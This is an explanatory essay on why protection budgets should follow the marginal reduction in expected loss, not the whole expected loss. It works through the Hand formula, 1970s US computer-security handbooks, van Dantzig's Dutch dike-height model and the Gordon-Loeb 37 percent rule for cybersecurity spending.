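# Sizing Risk-Reduction Budgets by Multiplying Probability by Value at Risk

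## The expected-loss rule and the arithmetic behind it

The expected loss from a hazard is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, added up over every possible loss. A warehouse with $5 million of stock and a one in a hundred chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The $5 million is the value at risk, the amount that would be lost if the warehouse burned down. (Bankers instead use the phrase for a quantile of their trading losses.) Insurers, engineers, regulators and security managers all use expected loss, and many of them base budgets on it. The expected-loss rule sets a protection budget equal to the expected loss or to a fixed share of it. If the budget equals the full expected loss, the warehouse owner should spend about $50,000 a year on sprinklers and watchmen.

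The rule is popular because it needs only two inputs and keeps people from spending millions on minor risks. However, it leaves out how much of the risk the money removes. Suppose the expected loss is $50,000. If a $50,000 sprinkler contract lowers the chance of losing the stock by a tenth, the owner pays $50,000 to reduce the expected loss by $5,000. If a $500 fire door halves the chance, the owner should buy the door and may have no good use for the other $49,500. The rule gives the same budget in both cases. Under certain conditions, the expected loss is an upper limit on what protection could be worth, but the right budget is usually well below that limit, as the arithmetic below shows.

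### A barge and a computer room

The best-known statement of the rule comes from Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide who should pay for a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew readjusted the lines that held a row of six barges to a pier in a crowded part of New York harbour. The barges soon broke adrift. One, the *Anna C*, was carrying flour. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it, and it sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to report the leak. The bargee, employed by the owner to look after the barge, had gone ashore at five o'clock the evening before.

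Hand reasoned that whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended depended on the probability that it would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand offered the algebra tentatively ("Possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief") and put no figures into it. He held only that it was fair to require a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

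The formula has been more influential among economists than among judges. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Later courts have rarely used it either. Much of its fame is due to Richard Posner, a law professor and later a federal judge, who from the 1970s presented it as the implicit economic logic of accident law.

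Read literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which is correct only if the precaution eliminates the danger, and most do not. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, therefore takes P to be the difference that the precaution makes to the probability of injury. Economists had already made a similar change. Grady (1983), in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence*, records that Posner and his co-author William Landes replaced Posner's original account of the breach of duty with a model that John Prather Brown published in 1973. Grady draws that model as two curves, the cost of each further unit of precaution and the reduction in expected harm that the unit brings. The best level of care is where they cross. Equivalently, Shavell (2024) states that at the efficient level, the saving from taking slightly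 less care equals the resulting rise in expected harm.

*The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives a small example that shows how much the correction matters. An accident has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. The injurer could prevent it for $60, and the victim could halve its probability for $40. If the other party does nothing, each precaution is worth taking, since $60 removes $100 of expected loss and $40 removes $50. Once the victim has spent the $40, though, only $50 of expected loss remains, and the injurer's $60 precaution is no longer worthwhile. The total cost to society, including precautions and expected losses, is $90 if only the victim acts, $100 if both act, and $60 if only the injurer acts. A court that took the victim's $40 as given and cleared the injurer would therefore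 accept a cost of $90 when $60 was possible. Anyone who draws up a security budget one measure at a time risks the same error by crediting each measure with the loss as it stood before the others.

In the 1970s, American government computing began to use the product of probability and loss. The National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology) published *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), a handbook for federal computer rooms. It introduced annual loss expectancy, which planners calculate by multiplying each potential loss by its yearly probability and adding the results. In one worked example, power failures cause delays of one hour, four hours, eight hours and a day, which would cost $3,000, $21,000, $67,000 and $260,000 and have yearly probabilities of 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09. The annual loss expectancy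 is $38,860, and the day-long delay accounts for about 60 percent of it. The Bureau intended this figure as a guide to "the amount of money which it is reasonable to spend" on each threat.

Taken alone, that phrase is the expected-loss rule. But the same handbook also requires a measure to cost less per year than the *reduction* in expected loss it brings about, and illustrates this with two overlapping measures. Measure K costs $17,000 a year and lowers expected losses by $42,000. Measure J costs $10,000 and on its own would lower them by $34,000. Both work equally well against the largest threat, so a planner who already has K gains only a further $14,000 from J. That is still more than J costs, so the planner should buy both.

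The better-known version followed five years later in the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), usually called FIPS 65, which adapted a procedure by Robert Courtney of IBM. The annual loss is the estimated impact in dollars multiplied by the estimated number of occurrences per year, and the analyst rounds both to powers of ten. Impacts run from $10 to $100 million and frequencies from once in 300 years to a hundred times a day. An event that costs $100,000 and happens every three years is recorded as about $30,000 a year. The Bureau thought estimates within an order of magnitude were good enough for most purposes and left any refinement until managers choose safeguards. This rounding can make each input wrong by a factor of about three, and so the product by a factor of ten. That is tolerable for finding the big problems, but a manager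 who copied the result into a budget could be wrong by the same factor.

### Putting both sides in the same money

To compare an outlay with an expected loss, an analyst has to put both in comparable units. Money now is worth more than money later because it can earn a return. Economists therefore divide a future sum by the amount to which one dollar would have grown by then, and call the result its present value. At 3 percent a year, a loss of $100 million thirty years from now has a present value of about $41 million. Analysts using the handbooks for computer rooms could mostly avoid this calculation by comparing yearly costs with yearly savings, which suits guards and maintenance contracts. For a wall that is paid for in its first years and then stands for a century, the analyst has to add up the present value of each year's reduction in expected loss and compare the total with the cost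 of building.

Deaths also need a monetary value to be included in the calculation. This is usually the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of death this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. The figure applies to small changes in risk spread over many people, not to what a particular person would accept to be killed.

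The result can depend heavily on such prices, as a case recounted in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* shows. In the 1970s Ford defended its decision not to fit an $11 safety feature to the Pinto, a car prone to deadly explosions, by arguing that fitting it to every car would have cost $137 million and avoided $49.5 million of damage. The jury still found Ford negligent. A higher price on each death would have narrowed the gap or reversed it. The article's own objection, which a better price would not fix, is that adding everything up hides the difference between each buyer paying $11 and a few people burning. It proposes comparing the heaviest individual burden with the heaviest individual risk before looking at the totals.

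### Finding the best budget

Let x be the amount spent on protection, V the value at risk, and p(x) the probability of the loss once x has gone on protection. With no spending the probability is p(0) and the expected loss is p(0)V. Spending x lowers the expected loss by [p(0) − p(x)]V, and it costs x, so

net benefit = [p(0) − p(x)]V − x.

The best budget makes this as large as possible. Raise x by one dollar, and the expected loss falls by −p′(x)V, where p′(x) is the slope of the risk curve (a negative number, since money lowers the risk). This fall is the marginal return. While it is worth more than a dollar, the spender should go on; when it is worth less, the spender has gone too far. The best budget, x\*, therefore satisfies

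−p′(x\*)V = 1.

The expected loss p(0)V does not appear in this condition. What matters is the slope of the curve at the point where spending stops.

A second form of the condition is often handier. The elasticity of risk to spending is the percentage fall in risk from a one percent rise in spending, or in symbols ε(x) = −x·p′(x)/p(x). Multiplying both sides of the condition by x\* and substituting gives

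x\* = ε(x\*) × p(x\*)V.

So the best budget equals the elasticity times the *residual* expected loss, meaning the loss still expected after the money is spent. Multiplying the elasticity by the expected loss before any spending gives too large a figure. The formula is most useful for a programme that is already running. If a firm spends $1 million a year, still expects to lose $5 million, and believes that one percent more spending would cut the risk by 0.4 percent, it can multiply 0.4 by $5 million to get $2 million. That is twice what the firm spends, so its next dollar would remove about two dollars of expected loss. It should spend more, though not necessarily $2 million, because both the elasticity and the residual loss will change as spending rises.

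The limit on the budget follows from the first equation. If the spender lays out the entire expected loss, so that x = p(0)V, two terms cancel and the net benefit is −p(x)V. This is zero if the spending eliminates the risk and negative otherwise, so a spender who follows the expected-loss rule exactly never ends up better off than one who does nothing. Any larger outlay produces a net loss. The expected loss is therefore a ceiling on the budget and cannot serve by itself as a target.

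The equation also gives a quick test for a proposal of fixed size. Net benefit is positive only if p(0) − p(x) is greater than x/V. That ratio, cost divided by value at risk, is the break-even risk reduction. A $6 million project that protects $100 million has to lower the probability of loss by at least six percentage points to break even. Applying the test requires knowing only whether the project can plausibly lower the probability by that much, not how likely the loss was to begin with.

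This calculus assumes that spending can vary smoothly and that each dollar reduces risk a little less than the one before. Often neither is true. Feldman and Kim point out that the barge owner in Hand's case had an all-or-nothing choice, since the bargee was either aboard or ashore. Similarly, half a flood wall may protect nobody. When protection can only be bought in large units, or the first million dollars does little until a second is spent, the marginal condition can give the wrong spending level. The planner then has to compare the total net benefit of each option, including spending nothing.

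### The same expected loss, three different budgets

Take a company with a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million, and so an expected loss of $10 million. Let protection work exponentially: every additional outlay of h million dollars halves whatever risk is left. If k stands for ln 2/h, the probability after spending x million is 10 percent times e^(−kx), and the marginal condition gives

x\* = ln(10k)/k

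when 10k is greater than one, and zero otherwise. The results for three values of h are as follows.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best budget | Probability left | Net gain at the best budget | Net gain from spending the full $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2m | $1.0m | 0.3% | $8.7m | about zero |
| $2m | $3.6m | 2.9% | $3.5m | −$0.3m |
| $10m | zero | 10% | zero | −$5m |

If each $2 million spent halves the risk, the company should spend about $3.6 million and accept a residual risk of 2.9 percent. At that point, the elasticity of 1.24 times the residual expected loss of $2.9 million equals the $3.6 million spent, as the formula requires. Spending $10 million would cut the probability to 0.3 percent, but the last dollar would remove only about 11 cents of expected loss.

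The best budget is largest when the price of protection is moderate, and smaller when protection is cheap or very expensive. If each halving of the risk costs $0.2 million, five halvings cost $1 million and remove almost all of the expected loss. If each halving costs $10 million, even the first dollar removes only 69 cents of expected loss, so the company should buy no protection and perhaps look for a cheaper method. On curves of this shape, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss, a bound that also underlies a rule of thumb for company cybersecurity. No fixed percentage would be right for all three companies, since the correct shares are 10 percent, 36 percent and zero.

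### Ceiling, ranking and target

The product of probability and value at risk works as a ceiling on spending. A manager can reject any proposal that costs more than the whole expected loss without studying how the proposal works, and rough figures are often enough. The product is less dependable for ranking risks. The Bureau's 1974 handbook has planners begin with the threat that carries the largest expected loss, which is a sensible place to start looking but a poor guide to where the money should end up. In the exponential example, the first dollar spent on the intractable $10 million risk removes 69 cents of expected loss. The first dollar spent on a risk a tenth as large, whose expected loss halves with every $0.2 million spent, would remove about $3.50. The product fails as a spending target for the reason already given, and the failure is worst when protection is either very effective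 or nearly useless.

Expected loss is a ceiling on spending only if the loss is small relative to the wealth of whoever bears it and the average loss is finite. In the 1974 handbook's fire table, a minor fire in the computer area has an expected cost of $9,700 a year. A fire that destroys the whole installation would cost $6.7 million, but its expected cost is only $3,342 a year because its probability is one in two thousand. The federal government can treat those two expected costs as comparable. An owner whose entire fortune was in the building would pay well over $3,342 a year to remove the larger danger, so that owner's ceiling is higher than the expected loss. Markovits, in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, faults the Hand formula on this ground, since precautions usually change the spread of possible losses as well as their average. In some models of catastrophe,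 the average loss is not finite.

The spender also has to be the one who would suffer the loss. Weil quotes an example in which a factory's smoke does $130 of harm to nearby residents, and a taller smokestack costing $120 would end it. The smokestack is worth building for the factory and the residents together. But if the residents have no claim against the factory, the factory's own expected loss is zero, so it would compute a budget of zero. That budget is correct for the factory alone but far too low when the residents' losses are included.

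Finally, someone has to be able to estimate the inputs. Power failures are frequent and leave records. For fraud, the 1974 handbook assumes that auditors would certainly notice a theft of one percent of the money passing through a program, and that an embezzler would tamper with no more than one program change in ten. These assumptions give an expected loss of $155,000 a year for three payment programs. The planner finds this figure improbable and revises it to $20,000. An anti-fraud system that costs $1 million a year would not be worth buying at either figure, but one that costs $50,000 would be justified at the first and not at the second.

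## Dutch sea dikes: a case where the calculation works

Dutch sea dikes are close to an ideal case for setting protection by calculation. The Dutch have measured high water at the mouth of the Rhine since the 1880s, which gives them a better record than exists for fraud. Their engineers know roughly what a metre of dike costs, and the state can spread the cost of both dikes and flood damage over the whole population. Even so, the best budget is a tiny fraction of the expected loss.

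On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. More than 1,800 people died, the sea covered over 150,000 hectares, and the damage was 1.5 to 2 billion guilders, about a tenth of annual national income. The government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Committee, to prevent another such flood. In October J. Th. Thijsse, head of the Hydraulic Laboratory in Delft, asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig and his colleagues had a provisional answer by December. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) sets out the full method.

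Meanwhile, the economist Jan Tinbergen had assessed the Delta Works, a plan to dam off most of the sea inlets. He thought the net cost of about 0.5 billion euros (in present currency) was not too high and equaled the material damage of the 1953 flood, according to Bos and Zwaneveld's *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (2017). That comparison leaves out how often such floods would occur and how many of them the dams would prevent, both of which Van Dantzig's method includes.

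### Finding the best height

Engineers had traditionally built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record there. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder counted how often high tides at Hook of Holland had passed each level between 1888 and 1937. Plotted on logarithmic paper, the counts fell along a straight line, so each rise of a fixed number of centimetres divides the probability by the same factor. On van Dantzig's version of the line, a level 75 cm higher is ten times rarer. Since the probability never reaches zero, no dike is completely safe, and planners must decide how small the probability of a flood should be.

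TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, from a textbook by the Dutch technical university, gives the simplest version of the model. The probability that the sea rises above a dike of height h in a given year is

P = e^(−(h − A)/B),

where A and B are constants, in metres, fitted to the tide record. B measures how much height it takes to make the danger recede. If the water passes the top, the model counts everything in the polder (the low-lying land inside the ring of dikes) as lost, at a cost of D. If the water stays below the top, nothing happens.

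The expected loss is then PD a year. Discounting shrinks later losses, while the growing wealth behind the dikes enlarges them. Van Dantzig combined the two effects in a reduced interest rate r', the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth. Added up over all future years, the discounted expected loss is PD/r'. Raising the dike from its old height h₀ costs a fixed sum I₀ plus I for every metre, so the total to minimise is

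I₀ + I(h − h₀) + PD/r'.

One more metre costs I. It also lowers the discounted expected loss, at a rate of PD/(Br') per metre. At the best height the two are equal, which is the marginal condition again, with metres of dike in place of dollars. Rearranging gives the best flood probability:

P = I·B·r'/D.

Expensive dikes and a high interest rate justify accepting more flood risk, and valuable land justifies accepting less. The formula does not include the fixed cost or the old dike height, so the planner has to check separately that the whole project is worth more than it costs.

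For South Holland, the Delta Committee put D at 24.2 billion guilders, I at 40.1 million guilders per metre, B at 0.33 m, A at 1.96 m and r' at 0.015. The old dikes were 3.25 m high, and the fixed cost was 110 million guilders. Multiplying I, B and r' gives about 198,500 guilders, and dividing that by D gives an annual probability of 0.000008, or about 1 in 125,000. The dike height for that probability is 1.96 + 0.33 × 11.74 = 5.83 m, where 11.74 is the natural logarithm of 125,000.

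### An expected loss of 32 billion and a budget of 0.2 billion

At 3.25 m, the sea would have topped the dikes about once in 50 years. The expected loss was about 485 million guilders a year, or 32 billion when discounted and summed. The best dike cost about 0.2 billion, so a planner who followed the expected-loss rule would have had a budget 150 times larger than necessary.

The gap is so wide because extra height greatly reduces the risk at little cost. With B at 0.33 m, each additional 23 cm halves the probability of a flood and costs only about 9 million guilders. Once the planner has paid the fixed cost, the first halving removes 16 billion guilders of expected loss and the next removes 8 billion. The eleventh removes almost 16 million, but the twelfth would remove only 8 million, which is less than it costs. The table applies the committee's values to five heights, with money in millions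 of guilders.

| Dike height | Yearly flood probability | Building cost | Discounted expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m (old dike) | 1 in 50 | 0 | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| 4.25 m | 1 in 1,000 | 150 | 1,560 | 1,710 |
| 5.00 m | 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 161 | 341 |
| 5.83 m (best) | 1 in 125,000 | 213 | 13 | 226 |
| 6.65 m | 1 in 1.5 million | 246 | 1 | 247 |

If the old dikes had been a metre higher, the ceiling on the budget would have been about 1.6 billion guilders instead of 32 billion, but the planner should still have built to 5.83 m.

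The 32 billion also exceeds the value at risk, the 24.2 billion of property and other losses in a single flood. It is larger because it covers all future years, and the model assumes the Dutch repair the dikes and restore the land after every flood. With a flood every 50 years, the repeated losses add up. Counting only the first flood would reduce the figure to about 14 billion, still some 65 times the cost of the dike. This correction hardly changes the best height, since with a flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year, a second flood is too unlikely to matter.

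### How much the doubtful inputs matter

Van Dantzig called several of the model's constants "rather badly known". The tide record covered only about 65 years, so estimating a probability of 1 in 125,000 meant extrapolating far beyond it, and the highest floods tended to lie above the straight line. When colleagues selected only storms that had followed a particular band of latitude, the extra height needed to halve the probability rose from 21 to 25 cm. Van Dantzig calculated a dike height of 6.73 m using the least favourable plausible values for all the constants. He thought this too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 m.

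An error in the value at risk, D, has a fairly small effect on the best dike height. Doubling D halves the best flood probability, which takes only 23 cm more dike. This matters for the hardest input, the price of a life. Van Dantzig rejected small sums because they would raise the dikes by a barely perceptible amount, which he thought emotionally unacceptable. But doubling the 1953 damage to allow for the deaths would value each life at roughly a million guilders, far more than he believed anyone would accept as a general norm. He finally doubled the property value to cover lives, shock and disorder together, and said the authorities should choose such a factor because mathematics and economics could not determine it.

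Van Dantzig also doubted whether expected loss was the right measure. It ignores the spread of possible losses, and a country may face too few comparable disasters for the average to be a good guide. A flood could be so large that the country lacked the means to reclaim the land. He kept expected loss mainly for simplicity. Raising D to allow for risk aversion would have added some centimetres to the dike without changing the method.

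Building a dike too low costs more than building it too high by a similar amount. In the table, a dike 83 cm below the best height adds 115 million guilders to the total of construction cost and expected damage, while one 82 cm above it adds 21 million. A planner who is unsure of the best height should therefore lean towards the higher dike.

### From the optimum to the law

In 1958 Parliament required the dikes of Central Holland to withstand a water level with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 5.00 m at Hook of Holland, rather than the calculated 1 in 125,000. According to *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006), the committee accepted the higher probability because it guessed that real floods would be 12.5 times rarer than the design water level, since a dike would usually survive some water running over it. That guess made the legal standard equivalent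 to the calculated one, because 12.5 times 10,000 is 125,000. Van Dantzig was not persuaded, and in his final report of 1960 he expressed great disappointment at the choice. Even without that guess, the 5.00 m standard removes 99.5 percent of the discounted expected loss in the table.

The standards for the rest of the country had a weaker basis. Kind explains in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* that the committee scaled the result for Central Holland to other coastal areas by comparing potential damage, without looking at what dikes would cost there. That is budgeting by value at risk alone, whereas the best probability in the formula depends on I and B as well as on D. Along the rivers, a separate committee in 1993 considered only standards of 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because it gave great weight to the damage that dike works had done to the landscape.

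Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, found a deeper fault in van Dantzig's own solution. Van Dantzig had assumed that after the first heightening, later works would only make up for sinking land and rising water, restoring the same flood probability each time. But if wealth grows, the expected annual loss at that probability grows too, while another centimetre of dike still costs the same. The marginal benefit of heightening therefore cannot stay equal to its marginal cost.

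Eijgenraam proved that under these conditions the planner should keep the expected yearly loss, rather than the flood probability, within fixed bounds. The expected loss grows as the land becomes richer and the water rises. When it reaches the upper bound, the planner raises the dike by a set amount, which brings the loss back to the lower bound, and then waits. The planner should build when the works would reduce the expected loss in their first year by as much as a year's interest on their cost. A positive net benefit over the dike's lifetime is not enough to justify building now, because with growing wealth almost any dike will eventually pay for itself, and waiting may be better still. If each heightening costs more than the last, the bounds rise over time.

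With van Dantzig's pessimistic inputs, the corrected plan raises the dikes by 236 cm at once, compared with his published 248 cm. It then raises them by 129 cm every 73 years, whereas he had assumed 75 cm every 75 years. In 1953, the flood probability could have been as high as 1 in 4,150 before work became due and should have been about 1 in 120,000 right after it. So 1 in 125,000 made sense for a newly finished dike. The legal standard is more fairly compared with the middle of the range, which Eijgenraam put at about 1 in 15,500 for 1953. Both bounds should have become stricter as the country grew richer.

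### Three regions instead of the whole country

By 2008 the Dutch economy was about five times larger than in 1953, and a Second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter. The works would have cost an estimated 11.5 billion euros. The committee again based its argument on the growth in what a flood would destroy, without analyzing costs and benefits.

*Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam et al., 2014) describes the analysis that the government then commissioned. Engineers estimated the cost of 20 possible heightenings for each of 652 stretches of dike. A survey of people living behind the dikes gave a value of a statistical life of about 6 million euros for floods, compared with 2.5 million for road accidents, and this estimate replaced van Dantzig's arbitrary factor of two. For each area, the model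 then searched for the timing and size of works that would minimise the sum of building costs and expected damage over at least 300 years.

Stricter standards were worth their cost in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse, the south of the Flevoland polder around the growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. The works there would cost 3.7 billion euros, 7.8 billion less than the committee's plan, and would cut the country's expected flood damage in 2017 from about 300 million euros a year to 100 million. Each investment would return at least 5.5 percent in its first year. The other works in the committee's plan would return about 1 percent on average, so the team advised postponing them. The government accepted the result in 2012, and the chairman of the Second Delta Committee agreed.

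The estimates for individual areas are imprecise. Where the model gives a best standard of 1 in 2,000, the 80 percent confidence interval can range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, mainly because the damage from a flood in 2050 is uncertain. The ranking of areas varied much less across the simulations, and the choice of three regions depends mostly on that ranking.

Cost-benefit analysis became one of three grounds for the standards that took effect in 2017. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017) explains that nobody living behind a dike should face a yearly risk of drowning above 1 in 100,000, whatever protection costs there. Stricter standards apply where a flood would kill many people at once or where the cost-benefit analysis supports them. The limit on individual risk protects people in thinly populated polders, where a calculation based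 on total damage might justify very little protection.

### Dikes that fail from within

In van Dantzig's model and its successors, a flood begins when water comes over the top of a dike. But a dike can also slide, or water can seep through the sand beneath it and carry the sand away until the dike collapses (piping). Eijgenraam and colleagues assumed that overflow would determine the flood probability as long as the dikes met engineering standards, but many did not. TU Delft reports that, in a national study of the dikes, river dikes designed for a water level of 1 in 1,250 a year often had an estimated flood probability of around 1 in 100. That is about 12.5 times more frequent than the design level, whereas the Delta Committee had guessed that floods would be 12.5 times rarer.

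In the Salland area of the eastern Netherlands, the estimated probability of dike failure from piping alone was 1 in 63 a year, according to *Effectiveness and reliability of emergency measures for flood prevention*. Part of that probability comes from uncertainty about the soil, which engineers sample at points that may be hundreds of metres apart. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection includes this uncertainty in the probability, so further drilling can change the estimate even if the dike stays the same. These findings helped bring about the 2017 change from standards for water levels to standards for the probability of flooding, which take the strength of the dike into account.

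Suppose, for illustration, that the South Holland dike had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of failing from seepage, whatever its height. The discounted expected loss could then never fall below 1.6 billion guilders, more than seven times the cost of the heightening. Raising the dike to 5.83 m would still be right, because seepage does not change how much water the extra height keeps out. But any further spending should go first to strengthening the base, and a planner who considered only height would report an annual flood probability of 1 in 125,000 for land that faced about 1 in 1,000.

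## The 37 percent rule for company cybersecurity budgets

Dutch engineers could use tide records to estimate how much safety another metre of dike would add. By contrast, a company may have a rough idea of how likely a breach is and what it would cost, but it rarely knows how far another million dollars of cybersecurity spending would lower that probability. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied how much to spend when the curve relating spending to breach probability is only roughly known. They found that for two broad families of curves, the best budget is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. This became the best-known rule in the economics of cybersecurity. Later work has extended it to many more curves and found plausible cases in which it fails.

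### The model

Gordon and Loeb consider a company with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or a website. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing more on security. L is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all, which the company cannot change. The expected loss is therefore vL. The company chooses z, its additional spending on security, and the breach probability S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds once it has spent z. The net benefit is

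[v − S(z, v)]L − z,

which is the earlier net-benefit formula in different letters. The best budget, z\*, again satisfies the marginal condition.

The model assumes that each further dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the one before, and that enough money can bring the probability as close to zero as the company likes, but never to zero. It also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average loss. Gordon and Loeb say that risk neutrality is unrealistic for catastrophic losses and exclude them, along with the protection of national assets. Carfora and Orlando (2024) note in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* that even for ordinary companies, a budget based on the average loss may do too little to limit the damage in an extreme year.

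Gordon and Loeb worked with two formulas that meet their conditions. Their class I, here called the power curve, is

S = v/(αz + 1)^β,

and their class II, here called the exponential curve, is

S = v^(αz + 1).

The constants α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. Let α be one per $1 million. On the power curve with β = 1, the first million halves the breach probability, and two million cut it to a third. On the exponential curve, each million multiplies the probability by v itself, so a vulnerability of 0.5 falls to 0.25 and then to 0.125. The best budgets are

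z\* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α for the power curve, and

z\* = ln(−αvL ln v)/(−α ln v) for the exponential curve,

or zero where the formula gives a negative number.

### Where the 37 percent comes from

The bound is easiest to see on the exponential curve. The expression v^(αz + 1) is the same as v·e^(−kz), with k = −α ln v, so every dollar removes the same percentage of whatever risk is left. Let m be the amount of expected loss that the first dollar removes, which is k times vL. The best budget is ln(m)/k, as in the earlier example of a $100 million loss. Dividing it by the expected loss gives the budget's share:

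z\*/vL = ln(m)/m.

If the first dollar removes a dollar of expected loss or less, the share is zero. It is 35 percent when m is 2, 23 percent when m is 10 and 5 percent when m is 100. The share peaks at 1/e, or 36.8 percent, when m is e, about 2.72. At that point, the company spends 37 percent of its original expected loss, expects to lose another 37 percent, and is better off by the remaining 26 percent.

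On the power curve, the largest possible share is (β/(β+1))^(β+1). This is 25 percent for β = 1 and 30 percent for β = 2, and it rises towards 1/e as β grows. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound held for every curve that met their conditions. Ten years later, Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, independently proved that it holds whenever the breach probability is log-convex in spending. Log-convexity means that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

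Lelarge's proof applies when the logarithm of the breach probability is a convex function of spending. The curve then never dips below its tangent at the best budget, z\*. The marginal condition sets the tangent's slope to −1/(p\*L), where p\* is the breach probability at that budget. Extending the tangent back to zero spending shows that the original expected loss, vL, was at least p\*L·e^u, where u = z\*/(p\*L). The budget's share of the expected loss is therefore at most u·e^(−u), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent. Since u is the elasticity of risk to spending at the best budget, the share can approach this limit only if one percent more spending there would cut the risk by about one percent.

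Lelarge also describes a situation that produces log-convex curves. Suppose a company can choose among many protections, each of which multiplies the breach probability by some factor. A sensible buyer starts with the protections that give the largest percentage cut per dollar, so each additional dollar removes a smaller percentage of the remaining breach probability. This argument holds only if the company can buy part of a protection and the protections work independently, so that an attacker who gets past one is no more likely to get past the next.

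The 37 percent is a share of the expected loss, not of the value at risk, so a company with a one in ten chance of losing $10 million should spend at most $370,000. It is also a ceiling on *additional* spending, since v already reflects the company's current defences. A company on the exponential curve with v at 0.5 and L at $10 million has a best budget of $1.8 million, after which it still expects to lose $1.4 million. If it then spent 37 percent of that remainder on more of the same protection, each further dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

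### Why the most exposed information may deserve nothing

The table gives the best budgets on both curves when L is $10 million, α is one per $1 million and, on the power curve, β is 1. The percentages are shares of the expected loss.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Best budget, power curve | Best budget, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.5m | zero | $0.1m (27%) |
| 0.2 | $2.0m | $0.4m (21%) | $0.7m (36%) |
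| 0.5 | $5.0m | $1.2m (25%) | $1.8m (36%) |
| 0.75 | $7.5m | $1.7m (23%) | $2.7m (36%) |
| 0.99 | $9.9m | $2.1m (22%) | zero |

At a vulnerability of 0.99, the expected loss is at its highest, but on the exponential curve the company should spend nothing. Each million dollars multiplies the breach probability by 0.99, so the first million lowers it from 99 percent to about 98 percent and removes only $99,000 of expected loss. With these figures, protection stops being worthwhile once the vulnerability passes about 0.89. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a plan to sell part of a business, where so many employees and contacts know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved. On the power curve, by contrast, the first million halves the breach probability however high it is, so the budget keeps rising with vulnerability.

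A company therefore can't decide where to spend its money by vulnerability alone. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou assume that the most vulnerable databases are the *easiest* to improve, because nobody has yet taken the simple precautions. Their hypothetical manufacturer has two databases, each worth $100 million, and buys protection in units of $1 million. The first database has a 20 percent chance of a breach, and spending z million divides that chance by 1 + z. The second has an 80 percent chance, and the same spending divides it by the cube of 1 + z. The manufacturer should spend up to $4 million on the first database, whose expected loss is $20 million, but only $3 million on the second, whose expected loss is $80 million. Spending $3 million on the second database cuts its expected loss to $1.25 million, so further spending would save little.

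This assumption about vulnerable databases is nearly the opposite of the one behind the exponential curve, and Gordon, Loeb and Zhou offer no data to choose between them. A company that ranked its databases by expected loss would misallocate money under either assumption.

### Curves that break the bound

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that Gordon and Loeb's conditions do not guarantee the 37 percent limit. He used curves on which spending z reduces the probability of a breach from v to v(1 − z/b)^k, so that spending b removes the risk completely. Each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk as spending approaches b, so these curves are not log-convex. The best budget can be as much as ((k−1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss, which is 44 percent for k = 3 and approaches 50 percent as k falls towards 2. Below 2, the curve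 violates a smoothness condition that Willemson considers unnecessary, and the maximum climbs towards 100 percent as k approaches 1. He could also change the tail of the curve so that the risk never quite reaches zero, as Gordon and Loeb require, without changing the best budget.

Exceeding the bound may matter less in practice than it sounds. Suppose the expected loss is $5 million, $5 million would remove the risk, and k is 2. The best budget is $2.5 million, half the expected loss, and it leaves the company $1.25 million better off. Stopping at 37 percent would leave it $1.16 million better off, about $90,000 less. When the best budget is close to 100 percent of the expected loss, the company gains almost nothing from protection, because it pays nearly the whole expected loss to remove the risk.

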